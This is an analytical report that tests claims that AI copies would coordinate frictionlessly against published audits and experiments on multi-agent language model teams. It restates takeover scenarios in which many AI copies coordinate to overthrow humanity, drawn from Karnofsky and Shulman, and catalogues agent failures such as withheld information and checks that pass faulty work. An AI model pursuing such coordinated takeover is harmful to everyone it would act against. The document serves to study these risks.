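# Coordination failures in multi-agent language model systems as evidence about the advantages of AI copies

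## What is claimed about AI copies, and what a multi-agent system is

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents that work on one task through messages, shared files or a coordinator. These agents run on large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop where it reads, reasons, uses tools such as a web search or a code editor, and gets the results. Companies have begun to use several agents together, often all on the same model, and researchers have begun to record how these teams fail. The agents lose information, repeat each other's work, misread messages and build on each other's mistakes.

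These failures bear on an older argument about the risks of AI. A program costs little to duplicate, so if a future AI matched a skilled human, its owner could run a great many copies of it. Several writers have made what this report calls the copy claim, that such copies would work together with little or none of the friction found in human groups. Some accounts of AI catastrophe rely on this claim, because a large, well-coordinated population of copies might defeat human opponents even if no single copy were smarter than a person. Today's teams of agents are a rough, early version of such a population. Whether their failures count against the copy claim depends on the version of the claim, and different writers have made rather different versions.

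### What the authors of the claim assert

Carl Shulman made an early and detailed case in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which discusses emulations, software models that reproduce the behaviour of human brains. He used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

In his mechanism, someone saves the state of an emulation, including its motives and loyalties, and every copy made from that state starts out with them. Psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software show how the saved version behaves. Because the copies' values may diverge as their experiences differ, each copy works for a limited time, consents to deletion, and is replaced by a fresh copy of the same state. This produces any number of workers with identical and stable motives, who could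 solve collective action problems (cases where everyone gains if all cooperate, but each does better by holding back) without a law to force them.

All of this concerns motives and trust. Shulman does not claim that messages between copies would arrive complete, or that one copy would know what another had found out. In one application he even wants to restrict communication, so that teams of inspectors drawn from rival superorganisms send only short, public messages in which nobody can hide a code. He applied the idea to intelligent programs in general, as well as to brain emulations, in a January 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

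The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known wording in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces, he writes that large human groups waste effort because their members never fully agree on a purpose. He says a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, "would avoid such coordination problems". "Such" refers only to problems that come from wanting different things, so copies could fit this description and still often misunderstand one another.

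Bostrom lists memory sharing as a separate but qualified advantage. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, digital minds could share memories "at least for some forms of AI". The same chapter introduces collective superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines, after Bostrom, as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Such a system does best on work that splits into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. Bostrom's account therefore leaves room for poor organisation to hurt performance, and the notes to *Superintelligence 5* add that the collective route generally brings larger communication costs.

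Of these texts, Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, is the most directly about conflict with humans. Its core argument estimates how many copies of an AI could run on the computing power used to train it. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running it takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel. The estimate excludes any extra hardware the AIs could rent with money they earn.

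Karnofsky's argument takes coordination as a premise. He asks the reader to suppose that humans have built AIs which "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and then asks who would win. In a footnote, he says he gives no detail on how they would coordinate, but suggests they could open email accounts and write to each other. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who attack through the internet, and to rebels who lie low until they see a chance to rise together. Such human populations would have the usual difficulties working together. His argument therefore requires very large numbers of AIs to coordinate well enough to revolt, but it does not require them all to be copies of one model.

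The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the strongest claims. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, with copies of a single AI chief executive in place of Google's 30,000 middle managers. He argues that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, the loss that occurs when employees pursue goals other than their employer's or lack the judgement to serve their employer's goals. A central AI would send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learn. Because the copies would communicate through latent representations (the patterns of numbers that the layers of a neural network pass to one another) instead of language, he expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again."

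The argument for "no miscommunication" depends on AIs being able to merge and to exchange internal states directly. Patel attributes these abilities to future AIs that can do basically anything a human can. He says he is not predicting what GPT-5 will do, and he is 25% sure that the picture is roughly right. In a closing note he considers the opposite design, in which AIs keep sending each other discrete tokens (the small units in which language models read and write), because having to compress a thought makes the sender work out what matters in it.

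### Four parts that evidence can test

Taken together, these authors make four separate assertions:

1. Copies share goals, so no copy works against the others or leaves them to do the work.
2. Copies share skills and knowledge, so whatever one can do or knows, all can do and know.
3. Copies exchange information cheaply, with little lost on the way.
4. Copies can predict and trust each other, so they spend little on checking, bargaining and enforcement.

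The four claimed advantages are unevenly supported. All four authors discuss shared goals, which Shulman treats as a result to engineer and Karnofsky assumes. Shared skills follow almost directly from copying, and nobody disputes them. The strong claim about easy exchange is Patel's, though Bostrom cautiously anticipates it in his remark on memory. The claim about trust is mainly Shulman's, and he bases it on exhaustive testing of a saved state, which requires much more than two programs being identical.

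One part of the claim can also be true while another is false, and for the evidence this matters more than who said what. Suppose a team of agents has a common task and no reason to compete, and still fails. This failure does not count against the first part, but it shows that shared goals are not enough for good coordination, so the claimed advantage of copies depends more on the third and fourth parts. A failure in which agents follow conflicting aims would count directly against the first part. The categories that researchers use to sort failed runs are useful here to the extent that they distinguish these cases.

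### One coding job, three copies

Suppose an online shop wants its checkout to accept discount codes and gives the job to three copies of one model. The copies have the same weights, which are the trained numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. Each copy also has its own context, which is the text it has in front of it, including instructions, history, messages and tool results.

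One copy is the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It reads the shop's request, looks through a few files and writes two assignments. The other two copies are subagents, the agents that carry out the assigned parts. Subagent A is to write a function that looks up a code and returns the discount. Subagent B is to change the checkout page to call this function and show the new price.

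Both subagents start with only general instructions and their own assignment in their contexts. This is the usual arrangement, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents under an orchestrator generally cannot see the full task. Each subagent then begins the loop, in which the model writes a plan and an action, the surrounding software carries out the action, and the result goes into the context for the next round.

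A opens the database, where the shop stores discounts as fractions, and writes a function that returns 0.15 for a code worth 15%. B works from the old page template instead of the database. A comment in the template gives discounts as whole percentages, so B writes code that expects the number 15. A's function does not exist yet, so B tests the page against a stand-in that returns 15. Both subagents' tests pass, each sends the orchestrator a short report saying so, and the orchestrator merges the two pieces. The next day a customer with a 15% code buys a $40 jumper and pays $39.94 instead of $34.

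The team went wrong because one fact was in A's context but missing from B's. The copies' goals didn't conflict, and either copy had the skill to write both halves correctly with both files open.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in a notation that makes the point precise. An agent's history, h, begins with its task. The agent's next action is a = π(h), where π is the decision function that the language model supplies. The environment returns an observation o, and the software adds the pair (a, o) to the end of the history. When the history outgrows the amount of text the model can read, the software cuts it. Copies of one model with the same tools share π but have different histories. The histories of A and B differ from the first line because their assignments differ, and they diverge further whenever one agent opens a file that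 the other does not.

*Copies share weights but not context.* The second part of the copy claim therefore holds only for what the model learned in training, such as how to program or how shops usually handle discounts. Anything a copy finds out on the job stays with that copy until it writes the finding down and another copy reads it. The first part has a similar weakness, because an agent's goals, meaning what its output steers towards, come partly from training and partly from its instructions, which are context. Two copies with identical weights can therefore pursue different goals if they have different assignments.

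Designers could give every subagent the whole file, but each copy would then have to read it, which multiplies the computation by the number of copies and fills up their limited contexts. The copies would also share the same information only until their next step. Designers therefore mostly rely on messages. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps all its history in one stream, whereas a team has to compress what it knows into messages, which loses information. They call this loss a "coordination tax". In the discount job, one line about units would have been enough and would have taken almost no computation to send, but A had no sign that it was needed.

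A has the same problem when it tries to predict what B will do. If it asks what it would do itself, it answers from its own context, in which discounts are obviously fractions. A can use their identical weights to predict how B would respond to a given text, but not to learn which text B has read. Even with the same text, their answers can differ because, as Reid and colleagues note, models pick their words partly by random sampling.

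Shulman's emulations have an advantage here because a saved brain state includes memories. One emulation could study the shop's whole system before being copied into two workers, who would then both know about the fractions. Shulman describes this procedure for jobs that need preparation. Software can do something similar with language models by starting several instances from one saved context. The workers then share what the original learned before the split, but they diverge again afterwards. Shulman's remedy for divergence is to delete the workers and start afresh, which also discards what each has learned since the split unless someone has saved or recorded it.

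### The four common layouts

The discount team had an orchestrator in the middle, and A and B could not message each other directly. Kim and colleagues distinguish four such layouts by which agents can message which others.

| Layout | Who exchanges messages | How the results come together | The discount job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody; each agent only hands in its result | Software joins the results without comparing them | The mismatch goes straight into the product |
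| Centralised | The orchestrator with each subagent | The orchestrator collects, checks and combines, in one or more rounds | The orchestrator can catch the mismatch if it reads the code as well as the reports |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus | A and B can settle the units if one of them raises the subject |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each subagent, plus some direct messages between subagents | The orchestrator combines the results after the subagents have conferred | B can ask A, and the orchestrator can still check |

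Communication between agents increases the amount of computing a system uses. An agent that takes up to k steps makes on the order of k calls to the model, and n independent agents make on the order of n × k. An orchestrator that runs r rounds raises this to about r × n × k, and d rounds of debate among equals raise it to about d × n × k. A fair comparison between a team and a single agent has to account for this, since a single agent given the same amount of computing could reason for longer.

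Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. The two are easy to tell apart when there is an orchestrator. Splitting the discount job in two was coordination, and the reports the orchestrator got back were communication. In a debate among equals, the two are harder to separate. The third part of the copy claim is only about communication. Even if A and B could have communicated perfectly, somebody would still have had to decide to split the job in two and where to split it.

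In all four layouts, a human designer decides beforehand which agents exist and which of them can talk to each other. Reid and colleagues describe a looser arrangement, a "distributed autonomous task force", in which long-running agents each have their own task and must discover the others before they can work together. Karnofsky's scenario starts closer to this arrangement. His AIs do different jobs at different companies, and would have to find each other and set up their own lines of communication before their numbers gave them any advantage.

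## Audits of failed runs

A researcher can find out why a team of agents failed by reading its trace, the full record of what the agents wrote and did. The best-known audit of this kind is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). It introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 ways such teams fail. Many later papers cite its figures, often inaccurately.

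### How the taxonomy came about

Cemri and colleagues collected traces from seven openly available systems working on programming, mathematics and general-assistant tasks. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate software companies by giving agents scripted jobs such as chief executive, programmer and tester. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, or on models of about the same generation.

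Six experts read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They noted what went wrong, grouped similar cases and revised the groups as they read more, without starting from a fixed list of faults. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory.

Several annotators then labelled the same traces separately and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is calculated as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two annotators each marked a certain fault in 20% of traces at random, they would agree on 68% of traces (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Agreement on 96% would therefore give κ = (0.96 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.88.

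The agreement score is high, but the annotators reached it through rounds of discussion in which they rewrote the definitions. It measures how consistently people who know the scheme can apply it. Another group of experts might have read the same traces and come up with a different set of 14 categories.

To label all 1,642 traces, the authors gave the definitions and worked examples to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its labels matched human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The percentages below come from the third version of the paper and are based on o1's labels. They are shares of all the faults o1 found, and one run can contain several faults, so the 15.7% for repeated steps is not the percentage of runs that repeated a step.

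| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeyed task specification | An agent breaks a requirement stated in the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeyed role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes a step that is already complete | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent drops recent exchanges and falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
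| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or missing information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent has a fact that another needs and does not pass it on | 0.85% |
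| | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes work that is wrong | 9.1% |

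Much of the literature still uses numbers from an earlier version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which drew on a little over 200 traces and put the first two categories at 42% and 37%. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) repeat those shares, with 21% for verification, in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on agent failures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, report that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". The 79% is the sum of the two older shares, but it does not show that base-model limitations were not the cause. The labels record what went wrong in a run, and a weak model can be the reason an agent ignored a requirement or repeated a step.

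### Which faults lie between agents

Three complaints are common in accounts of agent teams, and their counts in MAST differ greatly. *Redundant work* repeats something an agent in the team has already done. *Lost context* means that an agent acts without information the team already had, because the information dropped out of the agent's context or never reached it. *Role confusion* means that an agent does work or makes decisions that the design assigned to another agent.

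Step repetition, the nearest match to redundant work, is the most common fault at 15.7%. However, the label also covers a single agent that repeats its own last search, which could happen without a team. Role confusion is rare, and disobeyed roles make up only 1.5% of faults. Lost context is harder to measure from the table because it could fall under several labels. Loss of conversation history accounts for 2.8%, but this only covers an agent that loses its own history. If a fact never reaches another agent, the fault could appear as withheld information (0.85%), ignored input, or a failure to ask.

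Cemri and colleagues give an example from AppWorld, a test environment in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. A supervisor agent needed a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent had found out the required username format but did not tell the supervisor, which kept using the wrong kind of username. The supervisor never asked why the login kept failing, and the attempts continued until the task failed.

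The phone agent could have prevented this failure with one sentence, just as one line about units would have saved the discount job. The agent had nothing to gain from silence, even though the label "withholding" suggests a motive, so the fault counts against the third part of the copy claim, easy exchange of information, and not against shared goals. The labels also fit loosely. An auditor could blame the phone agent for withholding (0.85%) or the supervisor for failing to ask (6.8%). A labeller that is wrong about one label in seventeen also cannot measure a share as small as 0.85% precisely.

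The inter-agent category makes up about 32% of all faults. This is the figure most relevant to the copy claim, but it overstates how much went wrong between agents. It includes 13.2 percentage points for cases in which an agent reasoned its way to one action and then took another, which is a fault inside one agent. Without those cases, the category makes up about 19% of all faults, and even some of these, such as drifting off the task, can happen to an agent working alone. The three modes that clearly concern the exchange of information are failures to ask, to tell and to listen, and they add up to just under 10%.

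Some faults in the other two categories also involve more than one agent, though. When a tester approves a programmer's broken code, MAST classifies this as a verification failure, but it is also a failure of the team's checks. In the discount job, if a tester had read only the two subagents' reports, the fault would have been labelled "incomplete verification", although the cause was that a fact known to A never reached B. The 19% figure is therefore rough and could be too high or too low.

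The table also has no category for agents that work against one another. This is weak evidence for shared goals, since the designers gave each team one task and no agent had anything to gain at the others' expense.

### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures. They compare agent teams to human organisations, in which capable people can still fail together if the organisation is badly structured. If they are right, these failures would also matter for copies much more capable than today's.

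Their main evidence comes from repairs to ChatDev that left the underlying model unchanged. In the original system, an agent in a junior role could end a discussion before the team had met all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could close a discussion, and success on a set of small programming projects rose by 9.4 percentage points. A larger change, which added a check of the finished program against the task's overall goal, raised success by 15.6 points over the original system.

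These gains are small in absolute terms. The original ChatDev completed 8 of the set's 32 projects, and the two repaired versions completed 11 and 13. With so few projects, a difference of three or five could easily be luck. Even the better repair left 19 projects unfinished, so these design changes were not enough either.

An experiment that improves the design while holding the model fixed can show that design matters, but not whether better models would be enough. Answering that requires testing better models with the same design. Tests on newer models come closer to doing this.

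Several of the largest entries in the table look like faults that a better model would commit less often. An agent that contradicts its own reasoning, overlooks a stated requirement or fails to notice that it has finished is making an individual error. *MASLab* (2025), which presents a shared code base for running many multi-agent methods under the same conditions, reports an even clearer case. It examines the error logs of AgentVerse, a system that begins by having a model recruit a team of agents in a prescribed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small openly available model, formatting mistakes made up 53% of failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and about a fifth on a set of graduate-level science questions. Runs that fail because of formatting mistakes provide very little evidence about how well agents work together.

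Ordinary software could also take over part of the job. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which reports the same category shares as MAST, proposes that conventional code should track the state of the work, decide when it is complete and run the checks, while the language model only reasons about causes. The paper predicts that this would eliminate the system design and verification failures, which make up over two-thirds of the total. That seems too optimistic, since a model can break a stated requirement even when conventional code controls the loop. But such code could probably reduce repeated steps and missed stopping points, and copies could use it too.

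The conjecture is stronger for the faults that do lie between agents. *ToMAS* (2026) starts from the observation that agents often fail to combine information held by different members even when their messages arrive, and its benchmark turns such failures into tests of whether a model can track what other agents know. Better channels would not fix this, because the sender has to realise that the other agent lacks a fact and the receiver has to see why the fact matters. Better models might, since nothing in AppWorld's design stopped the phone agent from mentioning the username format, and a more capable model might well have done so.

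So the repairs support a modest version of the conjecture, that a team's design affects how well a given model performs, but they do not show that coordination failures will persist as models improve. The comparison with human organisations is also untested, because nobody ran human teams on the same tasks. The 6.8% share for failures to ask might be higher or lower than a human team's. An audit of only a team's traces also cannot measure error amplification, which is the team's error rate relative to that of a single agent.

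### Finding the agent at fault

A group of copies could tolerate many mistakes if it could find them quickly. The fourth part of the copy claim, that copies put little effort into checking one another, depends partly on this ability. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify the source of a failure from the trace.

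The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human annotators identified the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They recorded the step at which it occurred and the agent responsible.

Under this rule, the blame often falls far from where the error appears. In the discount job, the wrong price appears on the checkout page, in B's half of the code. But the orchestrator's assignment came first, and a line about units in it would have prevented the error. The orchestrator is therefore the responsible agent, even though its message contained nothing false.

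Zhang and colleagues gave the traces to language models in different ways, such as all at once or step by step. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. According to Zhang and colleagues, even o1 and DeepSeek R1, two of the strongest reasoning models at the time, were not good enough for practical use.

The gap between the two scores matters for repair. A team that knows which agent failed can replace or rerun it, but without knowing the step, the team has to discard sound work along with the mistake.

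Zhang and colleagues conclude on their project page that language models are fundamentally limited in how they find and reason about errors in long histories, and that stronger reasoning or larger models alone would not solve the problem. The evidence is too thin for so strong a conclusion. It comes from models now well over a year old, and includes only two reasoning models, which is too few to establish a trend. The test is also harder than the task many teams would face in practice. An auditor with only a trace has to imagine what would have happened if the suspect step had been different, whereas a team with access to its own system could replace that step and run the task again.

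The low scores are a reason for caution about any label that requires a judgement about causes. They do not directly undermine o1's labels in MAST, because recognising that a run contains repeated steps is easier than finding the one step that made it fail, and Cemri and colleagues checked their labels against human ones.

### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

The agents in MAST's systems mostly divide the work. In debate, every agent gets the same question and the agents try to correct each other. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) audits debate systems.

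They ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and general knowledge, usually with three, five or seven agents on openly available models of between 3 and 120 billion parameters. In a typical debate, the agents first answered separately. They then read each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers, for up to four more rounds. If they never agreed, a moderator picked the answer. Of the 7,300 tasks, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of those that went beyond one round.

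The taxonomy has six broad categories, which were fixed in advance, and a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, did most of the sorting into finer types. Three people also annotated each of 200 failed debates. When they described the errors in their own words, 93.4% of what they found fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels. The automatic labels matched the agreed human ones fairly closely, with an F1 score (out of 1, lowered by both missed and false labels) of 0.84 on the detailed labels and 0.91 on the broad ones.

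In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents failed to recover from an error, and in 83.4% they reached a faulty consensus, such as agreeing before anyone had checked the evidence. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that contains an error and ends with the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to recover.

A comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%. But the agents kept a wrong reading of the question after a correction in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. This supports Pitre and colleagues' view that a team's success depends more on correcting mistakes than on avoiding them. The labelling exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the prompt for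 successful ones hid the outcome.

The results on how groups changed their minds are more encouraging than the taxonomy, because discussion helped on balance. Across the six subjects outside coding, an initially wrong majority ended up with the right answer in 20.7% of debates, and an initially right majority ended up wrong in only 3.6%. But groups stayed wrong in 40.6% of debates, and correct minorities lost out more than twice as often as they persuaded the others (13.5% against 5.8%). Ethics was the one subject where discussion did more harm than good, with right majorities ending up wrong in 12.3% of debates and wrong majorities ending up right in 3.3%.

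Pitre and colleagues also used the same questions to compare designs that differed in one respect. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. But access to documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. This fits a criticism that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take from Ao and colleagues, that an apparent gain from a new team structure may come from extra information.

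The finding on team size is some evidence against the idea that numbers alone make copies powerful, but it applies to a narrow setting. Seven agents that answer the same question have little work to divide. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their debates do not cover software projects, shared files or long tasks, where extra workers could each do something different.

In the runs Pitre and colleagues studied, teams in which every agent used the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover. They suggest that such agents may "coordinate easily but share blind spots". This is plausible because copies that learned the same mistake in training would find it convincing when another copy repeats it. However, they say in their appendix that they do not compare the same-model and mixed teams because the two worked on different sets of questions. The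 difference could come entirely from the questions, so the suggestion remains a hypothesis.

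## Experiments that compare one agent with a team at equal cost

Researchers give the same tasks to a single agent and to a team, and try to give both the same resources. Otherwise the team may do better only because it read and wrote more. These experiments can show how one agent would have done on the team's job, which an audit of the team's traces cannot show.

*PACE* (2026), a framework for such comparisons, uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. A single agent answers a question once, uses 500 tokens and is right 60% of the time. Three agents each answer the question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Together they use 3,600 tokens, 7.2 times as many, and are right 70% of the time. But a majority vote over three independent attempts would be right 64.8% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4) without any communication, so nearly half of the gain could come from the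 extra attempts. Some of the rest could come from longer thinking.

The same doubt applies to real results. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers wrote better programs than a solo agent did. But they also made at least 44 tool calls, compared with 19 to 22 for the solo agent, and one kind of team took about 3.5 times as long. Teams can evidently use extra computation to write better programs, but a single agent might have done just as well with the same computation.

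"Equal cost" can mean equal tokens, model calls, money or time, and the choice affects whether the single agent or the team does better. A time limit favours a team, because its members work in parallel, while a token limit favours a single agent, because a team spends some of its tokens on messages. A fair comparison also gives the agent and the team the same information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave five team designs the same model, tools and prompts on 100 prediction-market questions, but let the amount of computing vary. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

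### The largest comparison

Kim and colleagues, whose notation and four layouts were introduced earlier, ran the largest of these experiments. The revised version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layout and a benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now well behind the best available. A team usually had three working agents, plus an orchestrator in the layouts that use one. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, so these were teams of copies.

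The team percentages in the table below are relative changes. On the finance questions, for example, +80.8% means that average success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success | Best layout | Worst layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research and analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
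| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

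The change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and layouts, but this average obscures the differences among them. The results for the last two software benchmarks in the study, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, are also imprecise, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks and its score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Traces from the two extremes suggest why they differ. A finance question about a merger has parts that agents can research separately. One agent read the news, another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and did not research any part in enough depth.

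Making a diorite wall in PlanCraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, move six pieces of diorite to the crafting grid, and craft. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had necessary work. The others used part of the budget and produced messages for the team to read.

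This is evidence of friction among copies, but some of the friction came from how the designers set up the teams. A team without friction could give the whole job to one member and do no worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues' teams could not do this because their layout required them to divide the work. Human teams would presumably also lose time if a manager split a three-step job among three people, though nobody tested this.

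A smaller test on BrowseComp-Plus mixed different models in the same team. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Most of the mixed teams included a weak model, which could explain the lower scores. However, one team combined two strong models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5, and it scored 20 points below the all-Gemini team. If that result held up, it would suggest that copies work together more easily than different models do, but it comes from a single configuration. In decentralised teams, mixing models raised scores by two points on average.

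### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens across all systems, at an average of 4,800 per trial, but their other figures suggest that total token use was not equal. They report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. Since the two had almost the same success rate, the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens by that count. Perhaps the matched budget covered only the reasoning and left out the text that agents reread at every turn. A single agent could also take at most 10 steps, while a decentralised team could take 27 (three agents each taking three steps in each of three rounds).

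If the teams used more computation than the single agent, their losses on PlanCraft are more striking, because the extra computation did not prevent them. Their gain on finance questions is less certain, because a single agent with three times the budget might have achieved part of it.

Coordination overhead, the extra work a team does as a percentage of a single agent's work, also needs a stated unit. Kim and colleagues describe it in one place as messages and in another as tokens, but their percentages match a calculation based on turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response. If T is the number of turns, overhead is (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent averaged 7.2, so the team's overhead was 285%.

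| Layout | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate | Error amplification in traces | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates. The three layouts in which agents communicate took 3.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent for roughly the same average success. The hybrid layout, which has the most communication channels, had the highest overhead and no better results.

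### The 45% ceiling

The paper's best-known claim is that adding agents hurts performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a task's instances. This claim comes from a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms, such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents.

The threshold comes from two terms: the number of agents, with a coefficient of 0.040, and the number of agents multiplied by the single agent's success rate, with a coefficient of −0.236. The two effects cancel, and extra agents stop helping, when the single-agent success rate is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above its average. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%.

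This threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient of 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other coefficient held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The evidence that a ceiling exists at all is also questionable. The −0.236 coefficient had a p-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis, meaning that a pattern this strong would rarely appear by chance. But configurations on the same benchmark are not independent, and the p-value rose to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues accounted for this. They still call the ceiling their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004 from the stricter analysis, but that value is for a different term, the single agent's success rate on its own. That term's coefficient is positive, so it shows only that teams also tend to do well on tasks that one agent does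 well.

The results by benchmark fit the rule loosely. On Workbench, a single agent scored 62.9%, well over the threshold, but decentralised teams still did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored 34.4%, yet three of the four team layouts did worse. Kim and colleagues report that the rule held in 94% of 16 model and benchmark combinations on the two software benchmarks. With only 20 tasks per score, though, some of this pattern would appear by luck, because teams would look worse against a single agent that happened to score high and better against one that happened to score low.

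A weaker version of the rule is plausible, because a team can improve little on an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time. But this limit depends on how hard the task is for the model, so copies of a stronger model could still be useful on harder tasks.

The regression as a whole also has limited predictive power. In cross-validation, where the researchers fit the equation to some configurations and test it on others, it explains about 37% of the variance in success rates. A much simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of overhead, messages, redundancy and error amplification add very little. Kim and colleagues report that the equation is better for choosing between layouts, and that it correctly predicted the best one for 87% of held-out configurations on familiar benchmarks.

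### What error amplification means

Error amplification is the error rate of a team divided by the error rate of a single agent:

A = E_team / E_single

Suppose each of five agents makes an error in 5% of its assignments. The agents work independently, software joins their results without checking them, and any error makes the combined result wrong. The probability that all five avoid an error is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the team fails 22.6% of the time and A = 22.6 / 5, or about 4.5.

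If a checker finds and repairs 80% of the errors before the software joins the results, each agent's contribution still contains an error 1% of the time. The team then fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, and A falls to about 1.

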